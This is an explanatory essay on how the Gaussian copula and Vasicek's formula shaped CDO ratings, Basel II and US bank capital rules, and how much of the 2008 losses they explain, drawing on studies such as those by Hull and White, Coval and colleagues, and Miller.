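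Arrangers could sometimes choose a rating agency for its lenient correlation assumptions. For CDOs of company debt, Standard & Poor's had originally set the correlation between companies in different industries at zero. This was less reckless than it sounds, because the agency allowed for recessions separately by raising every company's default probability. But structured finance experts at Wachovia, an American bank, called the assumption "outdated and implausible" and thought it helped to explain the agency's large market share. When Standard & Poor's revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible change of rating, and it was the only agency that had rated 14 of those deals. Even with the separate allowance for recessions, an arranger could see which agency's assumptions would produce the larger AAA tranche.

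### What the agencies said

Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, defended the ratings before Congress in October 2008. He said that virtually nobody, including homeowners, banks, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. He also denied that analysts had behaved improperly, and pointed out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that his agency had lowered its standards to please issuers.

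The SEC reviewed more than two million emails from the rating agencies and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and said the firm would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. In April 2010 a Senate committee released many more emails, which showed that staff felt pressure over market share and had some doubts about particular ratings.

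MacKenzie partly supports the agencies. He found no clear evidence that they saw the danger in ABS CDOs and ignored it for fees, and he thinks they were mainly extending a familiar routine to a new product. He also doubts that a decline in standards for the mortgage securities themselves can explain the disaster. He cites a study that found that, for comparable pools, the share of a deal rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007. He estimates that this share fell from about 24 percent of a typical deal to 19 percent, a small change compared with default rates that were often more than a hundred times what the agencies had assumed.

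But most of the agency staff he interviewed were CDO specialists, who had an interest in describing their mistakes as honest. Routine can explain why an agency used 0.3 for mortgage securities, but it does not easily explain why the agency in Griffin and Tang's study so often gave AAA ratings to more debt than its own model allowed. Sharma's claim that nobody saw the crisis coming also goes too far, because hedge funds and some banks were already betting against subprime mortgages.

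Goldman Sachs began to hedge or sell its mortgage investments in late 2006, months before the crisis, and suffered little financial damage. Around that time the bank had started to model ABS CDOs directly from the underlying mortgages, much as the specialists at the rating agency had done with Vasicek's model. It took its inputs from market prices instead of ratings or past defaults. Its results seem to have been considerably more pessimistic than those of the usual two-stage method.

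MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this modelling may partly explain why Goldman got out in time. They could not check this because the bank was facing lawsuits and they were unable to interview the people involved. MacKenzie also offers a different explanation, that Goldman's staff shared information across departments more freely than staff at most other banks. Someone could therefore connect what the mortgage specialists knew about bad loans with what the CDO specialists knew about correlation.

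## How bank capital rules used the formula and the ratings

Many of Goldman's rivals still owned large amounts of AAA tranches when the market collapsed, and regulators had let them own these with very little capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Accord, an international agreement of 1988, required banks to have capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. A loan weighted at 100 percent needed 8 cents of capital per dollar, while most home mortgages were weighted at 50 percent and needed 4 cents.

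The Gaussian copula affected capital rules in two ways. Basel II, the 2004 revision of the Basel accord, uses Vasicek's formula to turn a borrower's chance of default into a capital requirement. Salmon listed regulators among the copula's users without giving an example, and could have cited Basel II. An American rule of 2001 based the capital a bank had to hold against a tranche on the tranche's credit rating, and CDO ratings increasingly came from software that used the copula. American banks built up their mortgage securities under the 2001 rule, before Basel II applied to them.

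### Capital for a terrible year

Under Basel II, a bank with its supervisor's approval can estimate its borrowers' default probabilities itself. This is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee, the group of national bank supervisors that wrote the accords, gives the formula that turns these estimates into capital. In the notation used so far, it is:

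K = LGD × { N[(N⁻¹(p) + √ρ · N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ)] − p }

K is the capital needed for each dollar lent, p is the borrower's average probability of default within a year, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. LGD, or loss given default, is the share of a loan the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted in a downturn. N and N⁻¹ are the normal distribution and its inverse, as before. For loans to companies, the rules also adjust K for the length of the loan.

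The term beginning with N[ is the default rate in Vasicek's large pool when the state of the economy, Z, is −3.09, a level so low that only one year in a thousand should be worse. The formula subtracts p because banks should cover average losses from interest and reserves, and use capital for exceptional losses.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of mortgages, each with a 2 percent chance of default. The rules set ρ at 0.15 for mortgages. N⁻¹(0.02) is −2.054 and N⁻¹(0.999) is 3.090, so the expression in square brackets is (−2.054 + 0.387 × 3.090) / 0.922, or −0.929. The default rate in the bad year is N(−0.929), which is 17.6 percent. If the bank loses a quarter of each defaulted loan, it loses $4.4 million in that year. It expects to lose $0.5 million in an average year, so it needs $3.9 million of capital, about the same as under the 1988 accord.

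The committee set different correlations for different kinds of loan. The table shows their effect when each borrower has a 2 percent chance of default.

| Type of loan | Correlation | Default rate in the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards and similar | 0.04 | 7.1% |
| Other consumer loans | 0.09 (range 0.03–0.16) | 12.3% |
| Home mortgages | 0.15 | 17.6% |
| Large companies | 0.16 (range 0.12–0.24) | 19.0% |

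Where the table gives a range, the correlation falls as the probability of default rises. The committee reasoned that weak borrowers default mostly for reasons unrelated to the economy, and said that supervisors' data on companies supported this. It gave mortgages a higher correlation than other consumer loans partly because mortgage losses depend on home values.

For mortgages and other consumer loans, the committee "reverse engineered" the correlations. It looked for values that would make the formula roughly reproduce the amounts of capital that large international banks had calculated for themselves, and it did the same with supervisors' records of past losses. The rule meant to limit banks' risk was therefore influenced by the banks' own estimates of that risk.

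The 0.15 correlation for mortgages is half the lowest figure the rating agency's CDO specialists used around 2006, when they applied Vasicek's model directly to home loans. With a correlation of 0.3, the bad-year default rate in the example is 33 percent and the bank needs $7.8 million of capital, twice as much as with 0.15.

The committee said it chose a level as high as 99.9 percent partly because the inputs and the model might be wrong. But the safety margin comes from the same model, so it shrinks when the assumed correlation is too low. If the true correlation is 0.3, the default rate exceeds 17.6 percent in about one year in a hundred, not one in a thousand.

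The committee chose this model because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, since taking account of the rest of the bank's lending would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Essentially, only models with a single common factor and a very large number of small loans have this property. As a result, a bank that lends only in Florida needs the same capital for a given mortgage as one that lends across the country. The committee left supervisors to deal with such concentrations, and also required banks to run stress tests. It had not chosen the model for being the most accurate, and it told banks to use whatever model suited them for managing their own risks.

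The committee also assumed a normal distribution, which a single common factor does not require. It followed the economist Robert Merton, who had modeled a single company's default, and Vasicek, who had extended Merton's model. Because of this assumption, the formula shares the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence.

### What a AAA rating saved

American regulators took a simpler approach to securities made from pools of loans. Their rule, known as the Recourse Rule, appeared in the Federal Register in November 2001 as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001). It let banks look up the capital for a tranche from its rating:

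| Rating | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 |
| A | 50% | $4 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 |
| BB | 200% | $16 |

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of home mortgages with a 50 percent weight, sells them to a pool, and buys the pool's $80 million AAA tranche. It needs $1.28 million of capital for the tranche. It would need $3.2 million for $80 million of the original loans, or $6.4 million if they had a 100 percent weight. Some reduction is reasonable, because other investors now take the first $20 million of losses. Whether a reduction of 60 or 80 percent is reasonable depends on the rating.

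The saving could be larger in an ABS CDO. A bank needed $5.84 million of capital to hold $73 million of BBB mortgage tranches, but only $1.17 million to hold a $73 million AAA tranche of a $100 million CDO made of such tranches. The AAA tranche could be that large only if the correlation in the rating software was low. Standard & Poor's chose 0.3, so its choice helped determine how much capital banks needed, although no regulator had set the figure.

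Several commenters on the proposal objected to relying on ratings. They argued that the agencies did not design ratings for setting capital, and that an agency has a conflict of interest when the bank whose risk it is judging pays for the rating. The regulators replied that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the agencies, and that the market's trust gave the regulators confidence too. They kept the power to override a rating they thought inappropriate.

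This reply depended on investors checking the ratings, but fewer did so as CDOs replaced the careful buyers of BBB tranches. The rule also gave banks a reason to want a AAA rating whether or not they believed it.

Tranches that large banks held for trading generally came under separate market risk rules, so the savings above do not apply to all the senior tranches on which banks lost money.

### Did the rule lead banks to keep senior tranches?

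*The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) compares American banks' holdings of highly rated tranches before and after the change. On average, banks that had at least $50 billion in assets and were active in securitization increased their holdings from the end of 2001 until the third quarter of 2007. Smaller banks' holdings changed little. By the eve of the crisis, the large securitizing banks' average holdings were nearly as big as their regulatory capital.

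The timing fits the idea that banks were saving capital, but Miller says his results do not establish causality. The supply of these securities was growing quickly in the same years for other reasons. From late 2003, regulators also let banks exclude assets in their asset-backed commercial paper programs when calculating required capital. Some large banks used these programs, which borrowed short-term, to finance the creation of highly rated tranches.

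Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2011), in *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?*, also found that banks active in securitization held more of the tranches. Those banks may have been the best placed to save capital, but the evidence supported a different explanation, that they kept tranches to convince investors that the securities were good. According to Miller, Erel, Nadauld and Stulz tested the capital explanation on banks that had increased their borrowing relative to their capital after the 2001 rule, and found that these banks had not increased their holdings of the tranches.

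*Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much Across Banks?*, a later version of the study, reported that holdings of these tranches exceeded Tier 1 capital, the strongest kind, at some large banks but were trivial at the typical bank. The capital rule alone does not easily explain this difference, since the typical bank could have used the same low risk weights. The rule let banks hold senior tranches with little capital, but a bank also needed a reason to hold them, and an obvious one was that it had created them.

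Some of the best evidence that capital rules increased demand comes from insurance companies, although they followed different rules from banks. Miller cites a study by Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan, which found that insurers closer to their minimum capital held more of these complex securities in the accounts subject to capital requirements. These insurers had the most to gain from saving capital.

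The rules left banks with little protection against losses on the tranches, whatever their reasons for buying them. Miller reports an estimate that Citigroup had about 10 percent of its portfolio in highly rated tranches and CDOs, and equity capital of about 6 percent. A 60 percent loss on those securities would have wiped out its equity. The rule required capital of 1.6 percent for a AAA tranche, but another study Miller cites found that write-downs on CDO tranches averaged 65 percent. That average does not apply to Citigroup's whole holding, because ordinary AAA mortgage securities did much better than CDOs. Even so, Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012) put Citibank's write-downs on highly rated tranches at $17 billion in the last quarter of 2007 alone.

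### Which rules were in force

Basel II's formula came too late to affect these losses much. In the United States, regulators did not issue the final rule for large, internationally active banks until 7 December 2007, according to the FDIC's *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011). By then the market for new CDOs had collapsed. American commercial banks had bought and kept their tranches under the 1988 accord and the Recourse Rule.

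Banks in countries that adopted Basel II early could use the formula from the end of 2006, but only in the simpler "foundation" version, in which the bank estimates default probabilities and supervisors supply most of the other inputs. Basel II also set a temporary floor on each bank's capital requirement, which in 2007 was 95 percent of what the 1988 accord would have required. The floor fell to 90 percent for 2008, when banks could also begin using the advanced version, and to 80 percent for 2009.

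The formula could therefore have reduced a European bank's capital requirement by at most 5 percent in 2007 and 10 percent in 2008. That might have left some banks slightly weaker when the losses came, but it cannot explain why they already owned the securities. Banks had known the new rules since 2004 and may have planned for them, but planning could not lower the requirement.

The American investment banks are a partial exception. Miller cites research by Nadauld and Sherlund showing that these banks adopted Basel II's capital standards to satisfy European regulators. But the IRB formula in the committee's note is for loans. For tranches, Basel II based risk weights on ratings, and those weights were nearly identical to the Recourse Rule's. If capital rules encouraged investment banks to hold mortgage tranches, they probably did so through the ratings too.

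### What regulators changed and what they kept

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered American regulators to stop relying on credit ratings. For tranches, the regulators replaced ratings with a calculation based on the capital the underlying loans would need, the share of those loans in trouble, and the tranche's attachment point. The Basel Committee still allows ratings where national law permits them, but its revised framework sets a minimum risk weight of 100 percent for re-pooled securities such as ABS CDOs. So a bank needs at least $8 of capital per $100 of even the most senior tranche, five times what the Recourse Rule required for AAA tranches.

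The committee kept the IRB formula but changed some of its inputs. In the Basel III reforms, agreed in 2010, it raised the correlation by a quarter for loans to large or unregulated financial firms, because these firms had proved more likely to get into trouble together. For a borrower with a 2 percent chance of default, this raises the bad-year default rate from 19 to 23 percent.

Banks also used the Gaussian copula to calculate capital for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. They estimated the losses in each category, then used the copula to model how likely several categories were to have large losses in the same year. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* guidelines, finalized in June 2011, reported that 83 percent of the banks using copulas for this purpose used a Gaussian one. The committee warned that normal distributions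 "may underestimate the amount of dependence between tail events" and told banks not to limit themselves to models based on them.

Varma (2011), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well*, thought this response far too mild and saw no sense of urgency among the regulators. His criticism of the wording is fair, but the 83 percent is weak evidence of what banks were doing in 2011. It comes from a survey sent out in May 2008, four months before Lehman failed. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) shows that 18 of the 42 participating banks used copulas, and 15 of those used Gaussian ones. Those 15 banks were 83 percent of the copula users but 36 percent of all the banks surveyed. Another 12 banks did not model the dependence between losses.

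The IRB formula is still in use in late 2026. The European Union kept the formula when it began applying the later Basel reforms in January 2025, with a floor that limits how far banks' own estimates can reduce their required capital. British banks with supervisors' approval also use it.

The United States may soon drop the formula. In March 2026 American regulators proposed new rules for the largest banks that would remove internal models for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a summary of the official notice. The summary lists simplicity and consistency among the aims and does not mention copulas. Comments were due by 18 June, and final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). On that timetable,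 the largest American banks will almost certainly still be using the formula at the end of 2026.

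## How much of the 2008 losses the formula can explain

By February 2009, banks, insurers and asset managers around the world had written down $520.1 billion. ABS CDOs accounted for $218.2 billion of that, or 42 percent. Benmelech and Dlugosz took these figures from Creditflux, an information service for the credit markets. The table gives figures for some of the firms, in billions of dollars.

| Firm | ABS CDOs | Corporate credit | Everything else | Total |
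|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 34.1 | 4.1 | 17.2 | 55.4 |
| AIG | 33.2 | – | 33.8 | 66.9 |
| Merrill Lynch | 26.1 | 2.8 | 26.1 | 55.1 |
| UBS | 21.9 | 0.3 | 15.6 | 37.8 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Bear Stearns | 2.3 | – | – | 2.3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 0.2 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| All firms | 218.2 | 53.3 | 248.5 | 520.1 |

Citigroup, AIG, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS took more than half of all the write-downs on ABS CDOs. A write-down lowers an asset's value in the accounts, so the totals include falls in market price during the panic as well as permanent losses.

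The rating agencies used the Gaussian copula on CDOs but not on the mortgage securities inside them. If the formula had caused all the write-downs on ABS CDOs and corporate credit, it would account for about 52 percent of the total. Its direct share must be smaller, because many of the home loans would have gone bad whatever formula the agencies used. It may also have caused some of the other losses indirectly. CDOs had become the main buyers of BBB mortgage tranches, and Coval and colleagues argue that demand for structured securities made borrowing cheaper and fed the housing bubble, though they do not estimate the size of this effect.

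The desks that used the formula most heavily did not cause their banks to fail. In July 2010 one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said that people in corporate credit derivatives talked of losing a billion dollars, which would be "very notable" in normal times. MacKenzie and Spears put the loss needed to make a global bank fail at $20 billion to $50 billion. The write-downs support this account. Deutsche Bank had the largest corporate credit write-down among the firms that Benmelech and Dlugosz list, at $5.8 billion. JPMorgan, which had invented base correlation, wrote down only $1.3 billion on ABS CDOs.

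### Wrong default rates and wrong correlations

A rating model can understate the risk of a senior tranche because the default probability or the correlation is too low, or because the copula has the wrong shape. Vasicek's large-pool formula can separate the effects of the first two errors. In the pool described earlier, the senior tranche loses money once more than 20 percent of the loans default, assuming no recoveries. The table gives the probability of such a loss.

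| Each loan's chance of default | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 40.1% |

A bank might assume a default probability of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.3, the tranche is more than eleven times as risky as the bank thinks, but if the true default probability is 20 percent, it is about 120 times as risky. The comparison depends on the size of each error, since doubling the default probability to 10 percent raises the risk only somewhat more than tripling the correlation does.

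Correlation can also raise the chance of large losses only so far. If each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, the Gaussian copula never puts the chance of losing more than a fifth of the pool above 8 percent, whatever the correlation. No copula can put it above 25 percent, because a pool that lost more than a fifth of its loans more than a quarter of the time would have an average default rate above 5 percent. The figure can reach 45 percent only if the 5 percent estimate for the loans is too low.

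An ABS CDO is more complicated than this pool, and a fall in house prices raises every borrower's risk at once. Suppose house prices rise in five periods out of six, and 2 percent of loans default in each. In the sixth period prices fall and 20 percent default. The average default rate is 5 percent, but an analyst whose records cover only the good periods will estimate it at 2 percent and see almost no clustering of defaults. Leaving out the bust makes the estimates of both the default rate and the correlation too low, so how much blame each gets is partly a matter of convention.

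### How errors grow in re-pooled tranches

The simulation by Coval and colleagues of 40 pools of 100 bonds each also shows how such errors affect the ratings of re-pooled tranches. In their starting case, each bond had a 5 percent chance of default within five years, and creditors recovered half their money after a default. The correlation was 0.2 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6 percent, the mezzanine tranche the next 6 percent, and the senior tranche the rest. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and split it the same way.

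With these inputs, the mezzanine and senior tranches of the second round were both rated AAA. The table shows the ratings, without plus or minus signs, when one input is changed.

| Tranche | Original inputs | Correlation 0.4 | Default 7.5% | Default 10% | Default 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round senior | AAA | A | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second-round mezzanine | AAA | B | BBB | Off the scale | Off the scale |
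| Second-round senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If the default probability rose from 5 to 7.5 percent, the bonds themselves would stay in the BB range, but the second-round mezzanine tranche would fall from AAA to BBB. The second-round senior tranche would still be rated AAA at a default probability of 10 percent but would fall to B at 12.5 percent, so an analyst who tested only moderate errors would have missed the danger.

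The simulation by Coval and colleagues is good evidence that re-pooling magnifies errors, but it probably understates the danger of ABS CDOs. They changed the correlation only within each pool and kept the pools independent of one another, which real mortgage pools were not. So although their second-round senior tranche is still rated AA when the correlation is 0.8, correlation may have mattered more for real ABS CDOs. Their correlation of 0.2 also appears to be weaker than a ρ of 0.2 in Vasicek's formula. With that ρ, the formula would give the first-round mezzanine tranche a 9 percent chance of loss, compared with the 2 percent they report.

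### Which AAA ratings were defensible

*The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages* (Hull and White, 2010) examines the link between pools, a link that Coval and colleagues had left out. Hull and White asked how large a AAA tranche could be under the agencies' criteria, first for ordinary mortgage securities and then for ABS CDOs. *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* (Hull, 2010), a paper for a Federal Reserve conference, sets out the method and main results.

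According to Moody's records from 1970 to 2007, a AAA bond has a 0.1 percent chance of defaulting within five years, so a AAA tranche should have at most that chance of any loss. Suppose 5 percent of the mortgages are expected to default, the correlation is 0.1, and lenders recover 75 percent of each defaulted loan. The Gaussian copula then gives a 0.1 percent chance that more than 24 percent of the mortgages default. At 24 percent, lenders lose a quarter of the defaulted money, or 6 percent of the pool, so the tranches below the AAA tranche must be able to absorb losses of at least 6 percent of the pool.

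Hull and White repeated the calculation with a "double t" copula, in which the common factor and the factor specific to each borrower both follow a distribution with fatter tails than the bell curve. They also tried a recovery rate that falls from 100 towards 50 percent as more loans default. The table gives the lowest starting point that justifies a AAA rating when the expected default rate is 5 percent.

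| Model | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed recovery | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Gaussian, falling recovery | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| Double t, fixed recovery | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| Double t, falling recovery | 27.2% | 42.2% |

Real AAA tranches of subprime securities usually took losses only after the underlying mortgages had lost 15 to 25 percent. Hull notes that 5 percent or less of subprime loans had defaulted between 1999 and 2006, and that the Basel Committee used a correlation of 0.15. With those inputs, the tranches had enough protection under the Gaussian copula and roughly enough with one of the two changes to the model, but not with both. Hull and White concluded that the AAA ratings on these securities were "not totally unreasonable". Almost none of the AAA subprime securities had defaulted by July 2009, which is consistent with that conclusion.

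For ABS CDOs, Hull and White reached the opposite conclusion. They modelled a CDO of 100 BBB tranches, each of which absorbed mortgage losses between 4 and 5 percent of its own pool. If lenders recover 75 percent of each defaulted mortgage, such a tranche starts to lose money once more than 16 percent of the mortgages default and is wiped out at 20 percent. They split the correlation into a part common to all the pools and a part specific to each one. The table gives the lowest point at which the CDO's AAA tranche can start when ρ is 0.2.

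| Share of the correlation common to all pools | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% expected defaults | 14.5% | 37.9% | 69.1% | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian, 10% expected defaults | 39.7% | 73.6% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fat-tailed, 5% expected defaults | 85.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The AAA tranche usually made up more than half of a CDO built from BBB mortgage tranches, so it would start taking losses before half the CDO's principal was gone. Under the Gaussian copula, a AAA rating for a tranche that large is justified only if the underlying mortgage pools have little in common. Hull argues that if each pool already covers the whole United States, nearly all of the correlation should be common to all of them. In that case, the Gaussian copula justifies almost no AAA tranche. In the extreme case, where the BBB tranches are very thin and all fail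 together, the CDO loses either everything or nothing, so every tranche deserves a BBB rating.

These ratings would have failed under the Gaussian copula if the agencies had applied it to the mortgages with a strong national factor. They would have failed under the fat-tailed model even if the agencies had wrongly treated the pools as nearly independent. Part of the difference between the models comes from the falling recovery rate in the last row, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the copula.

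These results conflict with those of Coval and colleagues, who found that a second-round tranche could merit a AAA rating and then lose it after a small error in the inputs. Hull and White found that ABS CDO tranches should not have been rated AAA in the first place. Hull and White's case is stronger because they did not assume that the pools were independent.

The other disagreement is about first-round tranches. Coval and colleagues stress that a AAA rating required extraordinary confidence in the inputs, since doubling the default probability cuts their senior tranche to A. Hull and White found that AAA ratings on mortgage securities could survive the same doubling in most versions of their model. Part of the difference comes from the assumed recovery rates, which were 50 percent for Coval and colleagues' bonds and 75 percent in Hull and White's simplest mortgage model.

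### Does the copula fit house prices?

Hull and White assumed a strength for the common factor. Zimmer (2012) looked for it in data, comparing several copulas on house prices from 1975 to early 2009 in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada. The Gaussian copula understated how closely prices in different states were related. The best fit came from mixing a Clayton copula, which links low values, with a Gumbel copula, which links high ones.

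Zimmer's study is direct evidence that the bell curve had the wrong shape for housing. But its data include the crash years, which an analyst in 2004 could not have used. The study also covers house prices rather than defaults, and a small fall in prices can cause many defaults if borrowers have put little money down.

Zimmer (2015), in *Analyzing Comovements in Housing Prices Using Vine Copulas*, gives a practical reason for the Gaussian copula's popularity, which is that it extends easily to large numbers of variables and other copulas do not. The mixture that fitted best is indeed hard to extend, but the t copula handles a large pool almost as easily as the Gaussian does.

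Zimmer's finding is compatible with Hull and White's, but it suggests that the agencies should have changed the copula. Hull and White's tables suggest that the agencies could have kept it if they had applied it to the mortgages and allowed for a national slump.

### Losses that needed no copula

Lending standards had fallen before anyone modeled the loans with CDO software. By 2006 subprime loans made up 22 percent of new American mortgages, according to Coval and colleagues. Borrowers owed more relative to the value of their homes, more of them had taken out second mortgages, and more had provided little or no proof of income.

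The agencies' assumptions about house prices could also be wrong regardless of the copula. In March 2007 First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch what drove its ratings of subprime securities. According to the firm's chief executive, Robert Rodriguez, quoted by Coval and colleagues, Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that rose by a few percent a year. Fitch said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 percent for a long time. At 2 percent, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Rodriguez was criticizing Fitch, but if his account is accurate, the model's assumption about house prices made it fail before correlation was considered.

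Investors also misunderstood what a rating means. A rating measures how likely a security is to default, but not the circumstances in which it would. A catastrophe bond, which defaults after a hurricane, may have the same rating as a senior CDO tranche, which defaults in a depression. Investors should demand a much higher return on the tranche, because it defaults when they are also losing money on their other investments. Coval and colleagues found that senior tranches paid far too little to compensate for this risk, a problem that a correct probability of default would not have solved.

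Heavy borrowing meant that smaller losses could bankrupt a firm. Bear Stearns ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, so a fall of about 3 percent in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. It was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. When its lenders withdrew in March 2008, JPMorgan bought it with the Federal Reserve's help. Bear had announced only $2.3 billion of write-downs on ABS CDOs, and Lehman only $0.2 billion by June 2008, three months before it went bankrupt. Both figures predate the firms' failures and may be too low, but Lehman's best-known bad investments were in commercial property.

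Much of this overnight borrowing was through repos, in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day. The lender protects itself by lending less than the security is worth, such as $95 against $100, and the difference is called a "haircut". The economists Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick described the crisis as a run on this market. In their data, the average haircut on structured securities rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly half in late 2008. A bank that had financed $100 billion of securities this way would have had to find almost $50 billion elsewhere or sell securities. Lenders demanded larger haircuts partly because nobody knew who held the bad CDOs, so the formula may have contributed to the panic, but the banks were vulnerable to it because they relied on overnight borrowing.

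AIG had a similar weakness. It had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of the top tranches of ABS CDOs, and many of the contracts required it to hand over cash as security if the tranches lost market value or if agencies downgraded AIG. Gorton had helped build the model AIG used to judge these trades, which estimated from past data whether the underlying assets would eventually default. AIG had not asked him to estimate the risk of demands for cash. Goldman Sachs made its first demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007, when most of the tranches were still paying. When the contracts' market value began to matter for AIG's accounts, the company calculated it with a version of Moody's old binomial expansion technique. The agencies' ratings had helped make the tranches large and respectable, but AIG misjudged them without using a copula of its own.

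### What the official inquiry concluded

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in January 2011. The six members appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis was avoidable. They blamed weak regulation, poor risk management at large financial firms, excessive borrowing, falling lending standards and the rating agencies, among other causes. They also criticised models, writing that firms and agencies had let models replace judgment and that "risk management became risk justification". But this was one criticism among many, and it was not specific to the Gaussian copula.

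The four Republican appointees dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought the majority had blamed too many things and had put too much blame on American regulation, since Europe had also had housing bubbles and bank failures. They listed ten causes, starting with a worldwide credit bubble and including financial firms' decisions, some made knowingly, to concentrate highly correlated housing risk on their own books. Peter Wallison dissented separately and mainly blamed government policies that encouraged risky home loans.

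The three accounts disagree about politics, and their writers had political reasons to disagree, though none treats a formula as the main cause. The three-member dissent comes closest to discussing the dispute over the formula, but banks had to decide for themselves whether to hold so much housing debt, because a copula doesn't settle that question.

### A different copula with the same inputs

One can test the formula's own contribution by replacing it and leaving everything else alone. Take again the inputs that Standard & Poor's used for a CDO of BBB mortgage securities, including the correlation of 0.3. With the same limit on the AAA tranche's risk as before, the largest possible AAA tranche in a very large pool is:

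| Copula | Largest AAA tranche |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 73% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | about 50% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | about 30% |

MacKenzie's interviewee thought these CDOs would have been unprofitable at a Gaussian correlation of 0.5, which allows a AAA tranche of 45 percent. By that standard, a t copula with four degrees of freedom would have closed the market, and one with ten might have come close. The effect is this large because the BBB securities supposedly had very little chance of default, and the shape of the copula matters most for safe assets.

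The actual defaults are also less improbable under the t copula. With four degrees of freedom, 56 percent or more of the pool should default about once in 3,100 three-year periods, compared with once in 2.7 million under the Gaussian copula. That is still less than once in 9,000 years, so the assumed default probability was too low under either copula.

But the agencies might not have kept the same inputs. Standard & Poor's had chosen a correlation of 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to an older rule's, and an analyst fitting a t copula to that rule could have chosen a lower correlation. With ten degrees of freedom, a lower correlation would have restored the 73 percent tranche. With four degrees of freedom, even a correlation of zero allows a tranche of only about 64 percent. So whether a different copula would have prevented the losses depends on who would have set its parameters,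 and the agencies had little data and strong commercial reasons not to choose the strictest values.

Moody's switch from its binomial method to the Gaussian copula in 2004 is the closest thing to a real test. Arturo Cifuentes, who helped devise the binomial method, told a Senate committee in April 2008 that the assumptions used with the new approach seemed more relaxed, and that this might explain why ABS CDOs did so badly. According to a textbook cited by Benmelech and Dlugosz, the old method's strict diversity requirements had led managers to buy securities from outside housing.

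Cifuentes was defending his own method and called his rough calculation inconclusive. He also objected less to the copula's shape than to the default probabilities and correlations that came with it. Subprime and similar securities had been the main assets of ABS CDOs since 2003, and Moody's said it was changing its method because pools had become so concentrated, which made large losses more likely. This timing does not fit the idea that the new model caused pools to concentrate in housing.

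MacKenzie and Spears conclude that it would be unreasonable to blame the Gaussian copula models themselves, since they had such different effects in banks and in rating agencies. The comparison of copulas suggests this is a little too generous. With the agencies' own inputs, the Gaussian copula produced an AAA tranche more than twice as large as the stricter t copula did. Even so, a stricter copula would mainly have limited the market for ABS CDOs. Banks would still have held the other mortgage securities and loans on which they lost money, and Bear Stearns would still have needed to borrow $70 billion overnight.

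## Whether users' knowledge of the limits clears the model

Many people who used the Gaussian copula knew its faults, and its defenders argue that these users are therefore to blame for using it anyway. Some critics think the users' knowledge hardly matters, because no formula of this kind could have worked.

### Is correlation itself the mistake?

Taleb, one of those critics, told Salmon that "anything that relies on correlation is charlatanism," because history cannot prepare anyone for the day when everything goes wrong. His objection also applies to the t copula, which needs a correlation just as the Gaussian does. There is good reason for the objection, since a senior tranche loses money only in extreme conditions but nearly all the data come from ordinary ones. In good years, a pool with a high correlation can look safer than a pool with a low one.

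But it goes too far as a rule for all models. Anyone who prices a senior tranche has to assume something about how defaults cluster, and ignoring correlation usually means assuming it is zero. Some correlation models also seem to have given alarming results in time, including those that a few rating agency specialists and Goldman Sachs applied directly to the mortgages.

Taleb's view is more convincing as advice about what to buy. If nobody can estimate the chance that a tranche will fail, investors should leave it alone whatever its rating. Stanley (2012), in *Haldane And MacKenzie On Gaussian Copulas*, applies the same idea to regulation. He agrees with Taleb that the financial system should be smaller and simpler, since statistics can predict only so much in finance.

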